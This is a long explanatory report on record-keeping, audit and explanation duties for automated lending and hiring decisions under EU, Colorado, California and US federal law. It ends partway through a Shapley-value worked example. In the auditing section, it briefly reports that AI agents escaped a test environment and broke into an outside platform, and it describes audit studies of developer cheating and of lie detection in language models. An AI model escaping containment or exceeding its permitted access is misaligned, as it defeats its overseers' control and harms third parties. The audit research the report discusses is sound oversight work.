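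Partial replay can also test whether a mistake affected the outcome. The lender could run the case 100 times with the wrong company and 100 times with the right one, keeping everything else the same. Suppose the agent recommends refusal 70 times in the first set and 10 times in the second. The search error then very probably made a refusal more likely, although the lender can't be certain that this applicant would otherwise have got the loan. If the figures are 70 and 68, the lender should look for another cause. The test needs the original model, or one that behaves very similarly, so the lender should run it soon after a complaint, before the vendor retires that model.

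## Keeping records intact, for how long, and who may see them

The lender stores its decision records on its own computers, and it may later have a reason to change them. Suppose it emailed the refused applicant's notice on 20 April 2027 instead of 11 March, and so missed Colorado's 30-day limit. An employee could edit the date before the attorney general asked for the file. Access limits make this harder, but somebody always has permission to change the database. The lender therefore needs a way to show outsiders that nobody has altered the records.

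### Hash chains

A hash is a short code that software calculates from data. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one digit in the file produces a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each record's hash covers both the record and the previous hash. The formula in *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, is essentially:

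hash of record *i* = H(hash of record *i* − 1, followed by record *i*)

H stands for the hash function. If the applicant's refusal is record 500, changing the notice date changes hash 500. The lender calculated hash 501 from the original hash 500, so an auditor who recalculates the chain will find that hash 501 no longer matches. Removing a record from the middle or swapping two records also causes a mismatch.

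But someone who controls the whole log can repair the break. The lender could change the date and recalculate every hash from 500 onwards, which would take an ordinary computer a few minutes at most. It could also delete the most recent records, because a shortened chain is still a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a chained log for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, reports that its check accepts a log with the end missing, or even an empty one.

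### Why an outside party must hold the latest hash

To prevent this, the lender can send the latest hash to an outside party every night. The hash is a 64-character code that reveals nothing about the applicants. Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so if the lender later rebuilds the chain, its hash for that night will differ from the one the outside party holds.

The outsider must have no stake in the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service for its cloud customers, which can show that a log is unchanged only to people who trust Amazon. That doesn't help if Amazon is a party to the case. A lender has the same problem if its vendor both runs the scoring model and stores the logs. In the EU, the lender can use a timestamping company that meets the requirements of eIDAS, the regulation on electronic signatures and similar services.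 As *Mandato* notes, the law then presumes that the sealed data are intact, so an opponent has to prove otherwise.

A timestamp shows only that a hash existed at a certain time. A dishonest lender could keep two versions of its log, have both timestamped every night, and later produce whichever suited it. It is safer if the outsider keeps all the lender's hashes in one sequence that others can inspect. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to verify websites, does something similar. According to *Right to History* (2026), it supplies proofs that a log has not split into different versions, and it now protects billions of certificates.

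A lender that sends a hash only once a night can still alter that afternoon's records without trace until it sends the hash. Sending one every hour would shorten this period with almost no extra work.

### Merkle trees

To check one record in the middle of a chain, an auditor has to work through all the records between it and the next lodged hash, including those of other applicants. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. The lender lodges the root with the outside party.

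With four records, A, B, C and D, the software hashes A and B together, hashes C and D together, and then hashes the two results to get the root. To prove that C belongs to the tree, the lender supplies record C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor can calculate the root from these and compare it with the lodged one, without seeing any other applicant's data. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. Proving one record among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and one among the lender's 100,000 takes 17.

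### Missing and false entries

Neither structure can detect an event that the system never logged. *Mandato* says auditors can verify a log's completeness without trusting its operator, but they can verify only that no entry has disappeared since the log received it. If the lender's software crashes before saving a record, or the lender runs some applications through a test system that keeps no log, the missing records leave no gap in the chain.

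A hash cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written. If an employee records that a loan officer reviewed a file that nobody opened, the hash will show only that the entry has not changed since.

Other organisations' records can expose both problems. If the vendor bills the lender for 100,000 scores and the lender has 99,200 decision records, 800 records are missing. The email provider's log can confirm when a notice went out. The lender can also program its software to save each record before releasing the decision. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a related design, in which a receipt ties a decision to a durably stored record.

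Neither the AI Act's articles on logs nor Colorado's statute requires hash chains or Merkle trees. *AUDITA* (2026) reports that a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, specifies hash-chained records for AI agents and matches them to the Act's article on logging. A lender that wants to use hash chains can start from this existing format.

### How long the lender must keep records

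| Rule | Records | Who keeps them | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs | Provider and deployer | Six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Records needed to show compliance | Deployer | Three years after the decision |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Version lists, changelogs, update notices | Developer | Three years after creating the record |
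| California employment rules | Personnel records, including data from automated decisions | Employer | Four years |
| US Regulation B, on credit | Consumer loan applications and the information used to judge them | Lender | 25 months after telling the applicant the result |

The EU's six months is a minimum, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the period to suit the system's purpose and allows other laws to change it. Banks subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires, which may mean keeping them for longer. Providers and deployers are responsible only for logs under their control, so a lender that rents a model should settle in the contract who keeps which logs.

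The provider keeps its documentation much longer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. Two years after a refusal, a regulator could therefore find out how the provider built the model but not what the model did with a particular application.

Colorado's two retention periods also start at different times, so the vendor's can end years before the lender's. Suppose the vendor writes the changelog for version 4.2 in January 2027, and the lender uses that version until December 2029. The lender must keep records of its last decisions until December 2032, but the vendor may delete the changelog in January 2030. A lender can avoid losing the changelog by keeping its own copy of everything the vendor sends.

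### How long people have to complain

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant can sue a lender for up to five years after the violation. A lender that followed only Regulation B could delete the application almost three years before that deadline. Colorado's rule shortens the gap to two years. California's four-year retention period better matches its deadlines for workers' discrimination claims. A worker there generally has three years to complain to the state's civil rights agency, and another year to sue once the agency issues a notice allowing it.

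In the EU, national law sets the time limit for claiming compensation under the GDPR. Germany generally allows three years, counted from the end of the year in which the person learned of the claim. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act give the EU's AI Office five years to penalise an infringement, but the minimum period for keeping logs is six months.

People often have good reasons for complaining late. An applicant can spot a wrong debt on her credit report soon after a refusal, but she cannot see discrimination in a single decision and may suspect it only when a journalist or regulator compares thousands. Regulation B requires a lender to keep the relevant records once it learns of an investigation or lawsuit, but that doesn't help if the lender has already deleted them. A sensible retention period is the longest deadline for suing plus a few months for the lender to hear about the case.

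A written retention policy only helps if someone applies it to the AI system. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover the particular system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### The conflict with data protection

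The GDPR, by contrast, requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need, delete the data when they no longer need them, and in many cases erase them when the person asks. The right to erasure has exceptions for data that the law requires an organisation to keep and for data it needs for legal claims. If the applicant asked for erasure four months after the lender refused her, the lender could probably keep the decision record. It would have more trouble justifying keeping a copy of her bank statements that played no part in the decision.

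One way to protect privacy is to record less. *PerceptFence* logs details of each software decision but none of the text on the user's screen. The same approach would make many credit decisions impossible to investigate. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that protecting a record against tampering is useful only if the record contains a full account of the decision, not a summary. A full account is better for consequential uses, because a score alone rarely shows what went wrong.

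The lender can also reduce the risk by replacing each name with a case number and keeping the list that links them in a separate database, controlled by different staff. The records are still personal data under the GDPR, because the lender can reconnect them to names, but a thief who steals only one database gets much less. Limiting who can open the files helps too, particularly if the system logs everyone who opens one.

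Staged deletion means deleting different data at different times. The lender might delete network addresses and routine error messages after six months, supporting documents for approved loans after three years, and the remaining individual records after five years and three months. It could then keep only summary statistics, such as the refusal rate for people with short credit histories.

Deletion can break a hash chain, because nobody can recalculate the hash of a record that no longer exists. *Mandato* solves this by putting only the hash of sensitive data in the log and storing the data elsewhere. The lender can then delete the applicant's income and leave the chain intact. But her income would be easy to guess from a plain hash, since a computer can hash every whole number of dollars up to $20,000 in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The lender should add a long random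 number to the income before hashing it, and delete that number along with the income. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* suggests keeping the Merkle roots and proofs for deleted records, or accepting a date before which nobody can check the log.

A court can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025 a US judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, which gave the newspaper evidence while limiting the harm to users.

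### Who may demand the records

National market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation and training data under the AI Act, but they can see the source code only if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient. Deployers must cooperate with these authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, after a serious incident a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

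Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, now have to request documents through the market surveillance authority. If an equality agency suspects the lender of discrimination, the authority must pass on the relevant documents, asking the lender for them where necessary. This spares the lender duplicate requests, but it adds a step while the six-month retention period for logs is running.

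The AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can enter business premises, copy and seal records, and order a company to keep data. A national authority that suspects a violation can refer it to the Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act. If the referral comes three months after a decision, a company that keeps logs for only six months could delete them before the Office replies, unless the Office quickly orders it to keep them.

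An affected person in the EU can usually get a copy of her own data within a month under the GDPR. That copy may be enough to find a mistake, but proving discrimination requires other people's records, which she can normally get only through a court or a regulator. In the US, parties to a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from each other, and a judge can restrict who sees the confidential ones.

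Companies often refuse access by citing trade secrets. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The credit agency would not disclose how it had reached its assessment, and an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by providing too little information. The Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not rule out access in every case involving a trade secret.

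### What auditors can establish

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by what they can access. A vendor examining its own model has white-box access, which includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the training data. A lender using the vendor's model typically has grey-box access to logs, inputs and settings. An outside regulator often starts with black-box access, so it sees only inputs and outputs and depends on the vendor and lender for anything more. *Access Denied* (2025) adds access to documents such as internal evaluations, and cites earlier research that identified insufficient access as the main weakness of algorithm audits.

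How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and had auditing software estimate the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each model's average predictions for two groups. For all but the smallest auditing programs, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internal calculations cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The outputs already contain the information needed to compare two averages. A regulator checking whether the lender's model disadvantages people with short credit histories should therefore ask for many decisions before it asks for the vendor's model weights.

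The result was very different in a second experiment, with 1,500 models, in which the developer under audit cheated by sometimes answering a query with the model's response to another input. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the auditing software rated a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the software scored about 0.50, no better than chance, no matter how many queries it made. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, and access to all the internal layers added roughly another 0.11, bringing the average to only about 0.69.

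These were simple models with five inputs, and better auditing methods might do more with the same access. Still, the experiment shows why an auditor should not rely entirely on answers that the company produces for the audit. Sealed decision records offer a partial check, because the auditor can resubmit old applications and compare the results with the scores the lender recorded before anyone knew there would be an audit. A vendor could still cheat on new applications if it recognised the old ones and scored them honestly.

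Greater access can also produce misleading results. Goyal and colleagues tested software for detecting lies told by four large language models. With full access and plenty of examples, it scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it was trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind of lie, access to the internal layers made the results worse, probably because the software had learned features specific to its training examples.

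Auditors rarely choose how much access they get. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation. The researchers could examine seven questions agreed in advance but could not query the main model involved, and they had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report.

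## What explanation an affected person is owed

A decision record helps an applicant who was refused credit only if she can find out what is in it. The explanation path is the procedure for requesting and receiving the reasons for a decision. The lender first notifies her that it uses an AI system, then notifies her of the refusal. She can then ask for more information, get an answer, and have wrong data corrected. US credit law is strongest on the refusal notice, while EU law relies more on the applicant to ask.

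The table gives the time limits. The Colorado limits for requests come from the state's draft rules, and the final rules may differ in detail.

| Step | Colorado | California | US federal credit law | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | Before the decision; a public notice is enough | At or before collection of the data | None | On collection of the data; within a month if they come from someone else |
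| Notice of adverse outcome | 30 days after the decision | None | 30 days after a complete application | Without delay, for most consumer loans |
| Answer to a request | System details: at once online, ten business days by post or email. Personal data: 45 days | 45 days, extendable to 90 | 30 days, if the notice left out the reasons | GDPR: one month, extendable to three. AI Act: no limit |
| Correction | 45 days | 45 days, extendable to 90 | Usually 30 days, from the credit bureau | One month, extendable to three |

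### Notice before use

Someone who knows that software will score her can check her credit file first, or apply to a lender that assesses applicants differently. At this stage, Colorado's statute requires the deployer only to give clear notice that it uses a covered system and explain how to get more information. A prominent public notice close to the transaction is enough, so the lender could put a link beside the "submit" button on its application form.

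California's notice must contain much more, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. It must describe the categories of personal information that affect the output, the type of output, whether the output is the only factor in the decision, and what role a person plays in the decision. It must also describe the right to opt out and how the business will decide about people who opt out. The exemption for financial data exempts most loan applications from these rules. But if the invented lender is above the revenue threshold and uses software alone to reject candidates for its own jobs in California, it will generally owe those candidates the notice.

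In the EU, the GDPR requires an organisation to tell people about solely automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". From December 2027, Article 26(11) of the AI Act will also require deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes, or helps make, a decision about them. This includes decisions a loan officer makes using a system's score, which the GDPR's notice requirement may not cover.

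None of these notices can explain a particular refusal, because the lender has not made it yet.

### Reasons for a refusal under US credit law

Since the 1970s, Americans have had a right to know why a lender refused them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons in that notice or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it has 30 days to answer.

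The reasons a lender gives must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot rely on the common explanations that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so "Your score was 596" is not enough on its own. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan. It also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders usually use reason codes, which are short standard statements such as "unpaid debts reported".

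The commentary also allows the lender to leave out how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. She can guess that much, but "number of credit accounts" could mean she has too many or too few.

If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the credit bureau and disclose any credit score it used and the main factors behind the score. The lender must also tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute errors in it.

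Lenders have the same duties when they use complex models. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that lenders cannot excuse themselves by claiming a model is too complicated for them to identify its reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on its sample form when the real reason was something else. For example, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of what she had bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

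The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The two circulars do not appear to have been among them, though a lender should confirm their status before citing them. Even if the Bureau withdrew both, a lender that cannot say why its model refused someone would still break Regulation B, because the circulars only interpreted it.

### What Colorado adds

Under Colorado's statute, the deployer has 30 days from the decision to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it, instructions for requesting more information, and an explanation of the person's rights. The federal 30-day period can end earlier because it starts when the lender receives a complete application. If the lender receives a complete application on 1 March and refuses it on 20 March, the federal deadline is 31 March and Colorado's is 19 April.

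The statute does not mention reasons. The Colorado Department of Law read them into the duty to describe the decision, and its August 2026 draft would require deployers to state the principal reasons "with specificity". It also made special demands for several kinds of reason:

- If a reason was an inference, the notice must identify the inference and the personal data behind it. In the Department's example, an employer rejected a job candidate because it had inferred her socioeconomic status from her work history and location.
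- If a reason was a score or profile, the notice must disclose it, along with the underlying data. One example is a tenant who has to pay a larger deposit because a system gave her 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage.
- If one fact led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580, the notice must disclose that fact.
- If information was missing, the notice must list what the deployer would have needed.

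These demands would tell people much more than most reason codes do. An applicant who learns that an employer guessed her social class from her postcode could take that information to a lawyer. The law firm Seyfarth warns that organisations may need their vendors to start supplying explanations of individual decisions and information about where the data came from.

The Department's idea of specificity is less demanding than it sounds, though. The draft accepts "credit score and length of employment", and even "health condition information", as a sufficient reason. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who commented on the October version, explains the problem with such labels in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026). A rejected job candidate who learns that the employer considered "employment information" does not know what to investigate. If she learns that the employer recorded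 four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it.

Lenders may not have to provide most of the new detail. Under the August draft, a lender that sends the federal notice complies if it adds the instructions for requesting information and the explanation of rights. The notice need not describe the system's role or include the special statements about inferences and scores, so a refused borrower could be told less than a refused tenant. The draft seems more lenient toward lenders than the statute, which accepts the federal notice only if it "also satisfies" the state's own requirements, and a cautious lender would therefore describe the system's role anyway.

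The exception applies only where federal law requires a notice. In the Department's example, a bank sends a customer's overdue card debt to collectors because a system inferred from her location, credit score and payment history that she was unlikely to pay. If the bank sends no federal notice about that decision, it must send the full Colorado notice.

### The lender's notice, written twice

The lender could send the applicant who scored 596 this notice:

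> Thank you for your application. We have reviewed it and cannot offer you a loan at this time. We based our decision on our lending standards and on information from third parties. You can contact us with any questions.

This fails under Regulation B, because "our lending standards" is one of the stock phrases the regulation rejects. It would also fail under the Colorado draft. "We have reviewed it carefully" is misleading, because no person looked at the file.

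The lender's decision record contains everything it needs for a better one:

> On 9 March 2027 we refused your application for a personal loan. An automated system made this decision, and no employee reviewed your application. The system gave you a score of 596, and we automatically refuse any application that scores under 620. Two things lowered your score most: an unpaid debt of $1,150, and your use of 28% of your credit limit. Without the unpaid debt, you would have scored 646 and we would have approved the loan. Both facts came from Northgate Credit Bureau, which lists Harlow Collections as the source of the debt. Northgate did not make our decision and cannot explain it. You can get a free copy of your credit report from Northgate within 60 days, and you can dispute any mistakes in it. You can use the link below to see all the data we used about you, correct an error, or ask for a person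 to reconsider the decision. The same page gives the name and version of the system and the company that developed it.

The applicant paid that debt in January, so she can now see what went wrong and whom to contact. The real notice would also need the bureau's contact details, the date and range of the score, and a standard paragraph on credit discrimination. Neither federal law nor the Colorado draft requires the sentence about scoring 646, but it is the quickest way to show her that the debt decided the outcome. That sentence is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. The lender still has to calculate its reasons correctly, which is harder for a complex model than for the simple formula behind these figures.

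### Asking for more in the US

Under Colorado's August draft, the page linked in the notice must show details of the system and the names of its data sources as soon as the applicant opens it. She doesn't have to prove her identity to see this page, because it contains nothing private. If she wants her own data, including her score, she must identify herself. The lender then has 45 days to send the data and must explain any internal codes.

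Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, objected to disclosing scores. The Chamber wanted deployers to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, because people might use the scores to work out how a proprietary model operates. Someone who submitted thousands of slightly different applications might manage that, but one applicant learns very little about the model from one score. Federal law has also long required lenders to disclose many credit scores when they refuse credit. The objection is stronger for hiring tools, because a recruitment coach could collect scores from hundreds of candidates and teach others how to raise theirs.

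California's access right covers the output and how the business produced and used it. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a person can also learn the system's specific purpose and how the business will use the output in future decisions. Colorado's statute has no equivalent of the right to learn about future use, which would let a rejected job candidate find out whether the same score will count against her when she next applies.

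Unlike Colorado's statute, Regulation B has no trade-secret exception to the duty to give reasons, so a lender must name the factors that affected its decision even if its vendor considers them secret.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading European case on explanations concerns a phone operator that refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known as CK, because she had failed Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case, her credit score was actually good.

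Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. One Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken this rule, but CK had to go to another to have the ruling enforced. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the second court did not know what the agency had to do, so it asked the Court of Justice.

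The Court answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the system used and how.

The agency does not have to hand over its algorithm. The Court held that supplying a complex formula would not satisfy the duty, because most people could not understand it. One acceptable method may be to tell the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result, as the lender's second notice does in the sentence about a score of 646.

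If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, the data protection authority or the court examines the disputed information and weighs the competing interests. It can do so in closed proceedings, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Weighing the interests case by case is fairer than letting the company decide alone, but it is slow and depends on the judge. Suppose the lender's vendor submits its formula in a closed hearing. The judge would see 50 points deducted for an unpaid debt but would have no reason to suspect a mistake, while the applicant, who knows she paid, would not be in the room. The judge could solve this by letting her see the factors while keeping the exact weights secret.

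### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 gives people a separate right to an explanation, which will have little practical effect before December 2027. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone refused a loan could probably meet this last condition, although the lender might argue that nobody has a fundamental right to a loan. The test is what she considers, and she could point to her rights to data protection or equal treatment.

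She can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act does not define the main elements. On a narrow reading, the lender could answer that it refused the loan because the score was under 620. On a broader reading, it would also have to explain what lowered the score. The recitals support the broader reading, since they describe the explanation as a basis on which people can exercise their rights, and the score alone gives them little basis for doing so.

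The word "decision" matters too, because when a person decides, the deployer's decision differs from the AI system's output. Thornhill draws this distinction for Colorado, between the factors that generated an output and the institution's reasons for acting on it. If a loan officer refuses an applicant partly for a low score and partly for a gap in employment, the main elements should include both.

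Under Article 86(3), the right to an explanation applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, concludes that Dun & Bradstreet leaves Article 86 little scope, because the GDPR already requires an explanation of the individual decision. Radtke expects Article 86 to matter mainly for explaining the role of the AI system, for instance when several systems interact and the person needs to know which one failed before she can sue under product liability law.

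Radtke probably underestimates what is left for Article 86 to cover. The GDPR right is clearest for solely automated decisions, so if a loan officer really does weigh the score against other evidence, the lender can argue that it does not apply. Article 86 covers any decision based on the output. It is also more convenient for the applicant, because the deployer must always provide the explanation. Under the GDPR, after the SCHUFA judgment, the company that owes the explanation may be a credit agency the applicant has never dealt with.

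For consumer loans, however, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive fills much of the gap. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026 and cover most consumer loans of up to €100,000. A consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, even if a person took part. If the lender refuses the loan, it must promptly tell the consumer so and, where relevant, that it used automated processing. Article 86 will therefore probably add more for job candidates and benefit claimants than for refused borrowers.

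### Does the judgment help people contest decisions?

Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. In 2017 the Oxford researchers Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it required only a general description of how a system works. Radtke considers that dispute settled for now. The Court tied the explanation to the person's right to contest the decision, so a description that would suit any applicant is not enough.

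CK's case supports this optimistic view. The operator refused her despite her good score, so either somebody had made a mistake or the score did not mean what it appeared to mean. An explanation of how the agency had used her data would show which, and she could not have contested the refusal sensibly without it.

The sceptical view is that people need grounds for a challenge, and an accurate account of a procedure may not contain any. By the lender's figures, the applicant would have scored 620 if she had used 4% of her credit limit instead of 28%. A lender that told her only this would have told her accurately how a change in her data would have changed the result. She might then spend months paying down her credit card without learning about the debt on her file that she had already paid. The Court did not settle which changes a company must mention.

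An explanation also doesn't give the person a standard for judging the decision. If the model marks her down for a short credit history, the explanation can tell her so without telling her whether the lender was entitled to do this, or whether the lender has ever checked that people with short histories default more often. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale warned that a right to an explanation could leave individuals to police systems they don't have the time or expertise to challenge.

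Each side is right about a different kind of error. The judgment should help a great deal when a decision rests on wrong facts, provided the company mentions those facts in its explanation. It will help much less when a model uses accurate facts unfairly, a problem that regulators and impact assessments are better placed to find. The best test would be how many people get a decision overturned after receiving an explanation, but companies do not have to publish that figure.

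Consumer groups consider explanations a minimum. BEUC called for a right to an explanation in 2021, after the Commission proposed an AI Act without individual rights for affected people. EPIC told the October hearing in Colorado that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility.

Business groups object that detailed explanations are expensive, expose trade secrets, and require information that deployers do not have. The last objection is the strongest, since a small lender cannot make a vendor disclose how its model works. But the applicant has less influence over the vendor than the lender, and the lender chose the product. Making the lender responsible for the explanation gives it a reason to buy a system that the vendor can explain.

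The right to ask could weaken in the EU. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would let organisations refuse, or charge for, requests from people who abuse their GDPR rights for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might try to use this against an applicant who wants evidence for a lawsuit, although contesting an automated decision is itself a GDPR right.

### Correcting wrong data

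Once the applicant knows that the lender counted a debt she had paid, she can ask it to correct the record. Colorado's statute allows correction of factual errors but not of "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". She can have the debt removed and then ask for reconsideration, which should raise her score from 596 to 646, but she cannot demand that the lender change the score itself.

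The August draft gave the deployer 45 days to respond. The deployer could ask her for documents, such as the receipt for her payment. If the deployer had obtained the data from someone else and had no evidence to support the data, her word would be enough. This rule is sensible because it is hard to prove that a debt never existed. If the deployer refused to make the correction, it would have to give its grounds and explain how to appeal.

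If a lender corrects a wrong debt only in its own records, the next lender will still get the wrong debt from the credit bureau. The applicant therefore has to dispute it with the bureau too, which normally has 30 days to investigate under US federal law. In the EU, an organisation that corrects data must generally pass the correction on to everyone it sent the data to, so a credit agency that corrected the debt would have to tell the lender.

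Colorado's October draft tried to help people trace errors in data the deployer did not hold. The deployer would have 15 days to send the person a list of every third party that held the relevant data, with the categories each one held and instructions for contacting it. Crenshaw argued that no deployer could trace all its upstream vendors that fast, and proposed that it name only its direct supplier, within 45 days. The 15-day deadline does look tight for a long chain of data brokers, but a lender knows its direct supplier from the day it buys the data, so it could name that company immediately and have more time to identify the others.

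The August draft also required deployers, "where possible", to suspend an adverse outcome during the correction. This would protect a tenant whose landlord plans to end her lease, or a family about to lose a subsidy, but it would not help a refused borrower, because suspending a refusal does not give her the loan.

Delay therefore matters more to her. If the lender took the maximum time at every step, she would receive the notice 30 days after the refusal, her data 45 days after that, and the correction after another 45, for a total of 120 days. With the first version of the lender's notice, she would probably have to request her data before she could find the mistake. The second version already names the debt, so she could skip that request.

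The correction procedure cannot help applicants whose data is accurate. If a model infers from an applicant's correct address that she is likely to default, she has to challenge the inference by asking a person to reconsider the decision or by complaining of discrimination.

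## How reasons are drawn from a model, and how far to trust them

The applicant with the wrongly recorded debt would have got the loan if that one error had been corrected. In most refusals, though, several factors each lower the applicant's score, and the lender has a lot of freedom in choosing which ones to name. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on Regulation B, does not require any one method. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, point out that Article 86 of the AI Act gives companies no detailed instructions either.

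### Two accurate notices for one applicant

Suppose the lender switches to a scorecard, a model that adds up points for separate factors. Everyone starts with 400 points. An applicant gets up to 120 points for credit utilisation (the share of his credit limit that he uses), losing one for each percentage point in use. He gets one point for each month of credit history, up to 110. He gets up to 80 points for having few recent enquiries, losing five for each lender that checked his file in the past year. A new applicant scores 596, which is 24 points short of the cut-off of 620.

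| Factor | His record | His points | Maximum | Average | Below maximum | Below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 60% | 60 | 120 | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Length of history | 66 months | 66 | 110 | 100 | 44 | 34 |
| Recent enquiries | 2 | 70 | 80 | 78 | 10 | 8 |
| Total, with the base of 400 | | 596 | 710 | 653 | 114 | 57 |

To produce reason codes, the lender's software ranks the factors by how many points the applicant lost on each, then matches the top few with standard statements. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores, publishes a list of such statements for lenders to use. The lender fills in the reasons on the CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022), a model refusal notice, and leaves most of the other text as it is.

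If the software measures from the maximum, the main reason is credit utilisation, where he lost 60 points. If it measures from the average, the main reason is the length of his history, where he is 34 points below it. Both notices would be accurate, but the average applicant also loses 45 points on utilisation, so it does little to explain why he failed when others passed.

After the first notice, he would probably pay down his card. If his limit is $5,000, repaying $1,200 would cut his utilisation to 36% and bring his score to exactly 620. After the second notice, he might conclude that he can only wait.

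Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo say in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) that measuring from the maximum, or close to it, is common practice. The credit-scoring company VantageScore explains the idea behind this in *You may receive negative reason codes, even with a high credit score* (2018). The codes give the reasons why a score wasn't higher, so even someone with 825 out of 850 receives them.

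That is useful to a person with 825 points, but a refused applicant wants to know why he failed. The federal commentary suggests comparing him with the average of all applicants, or of those who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. It allows other methods only if their results are "substantially similar". A lender that measures from the maximum should therefore check how often its lists of reasons differ from those produced by comparison with an average.

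### Shapley values

Software for complex models usually divides up the score with a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, as a way to share a group's earnings among its members. Start with the average applicant's points and switch to the refused applicant's points one factor at a time. Each switch changes the score, and in some models the size of the change depends on which factors have already switched. A factor's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders:

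φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of factors and *k* is the factor of interest. The sum runs over every set *S* of the other factors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in *S*. v(S) is the score when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have their average values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* switch before *k*.

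For the length of the applicant's history, the calculation has four parts.

| Factors already switched | Score before | Score after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 653 | 619 | −34 | 1/3 |
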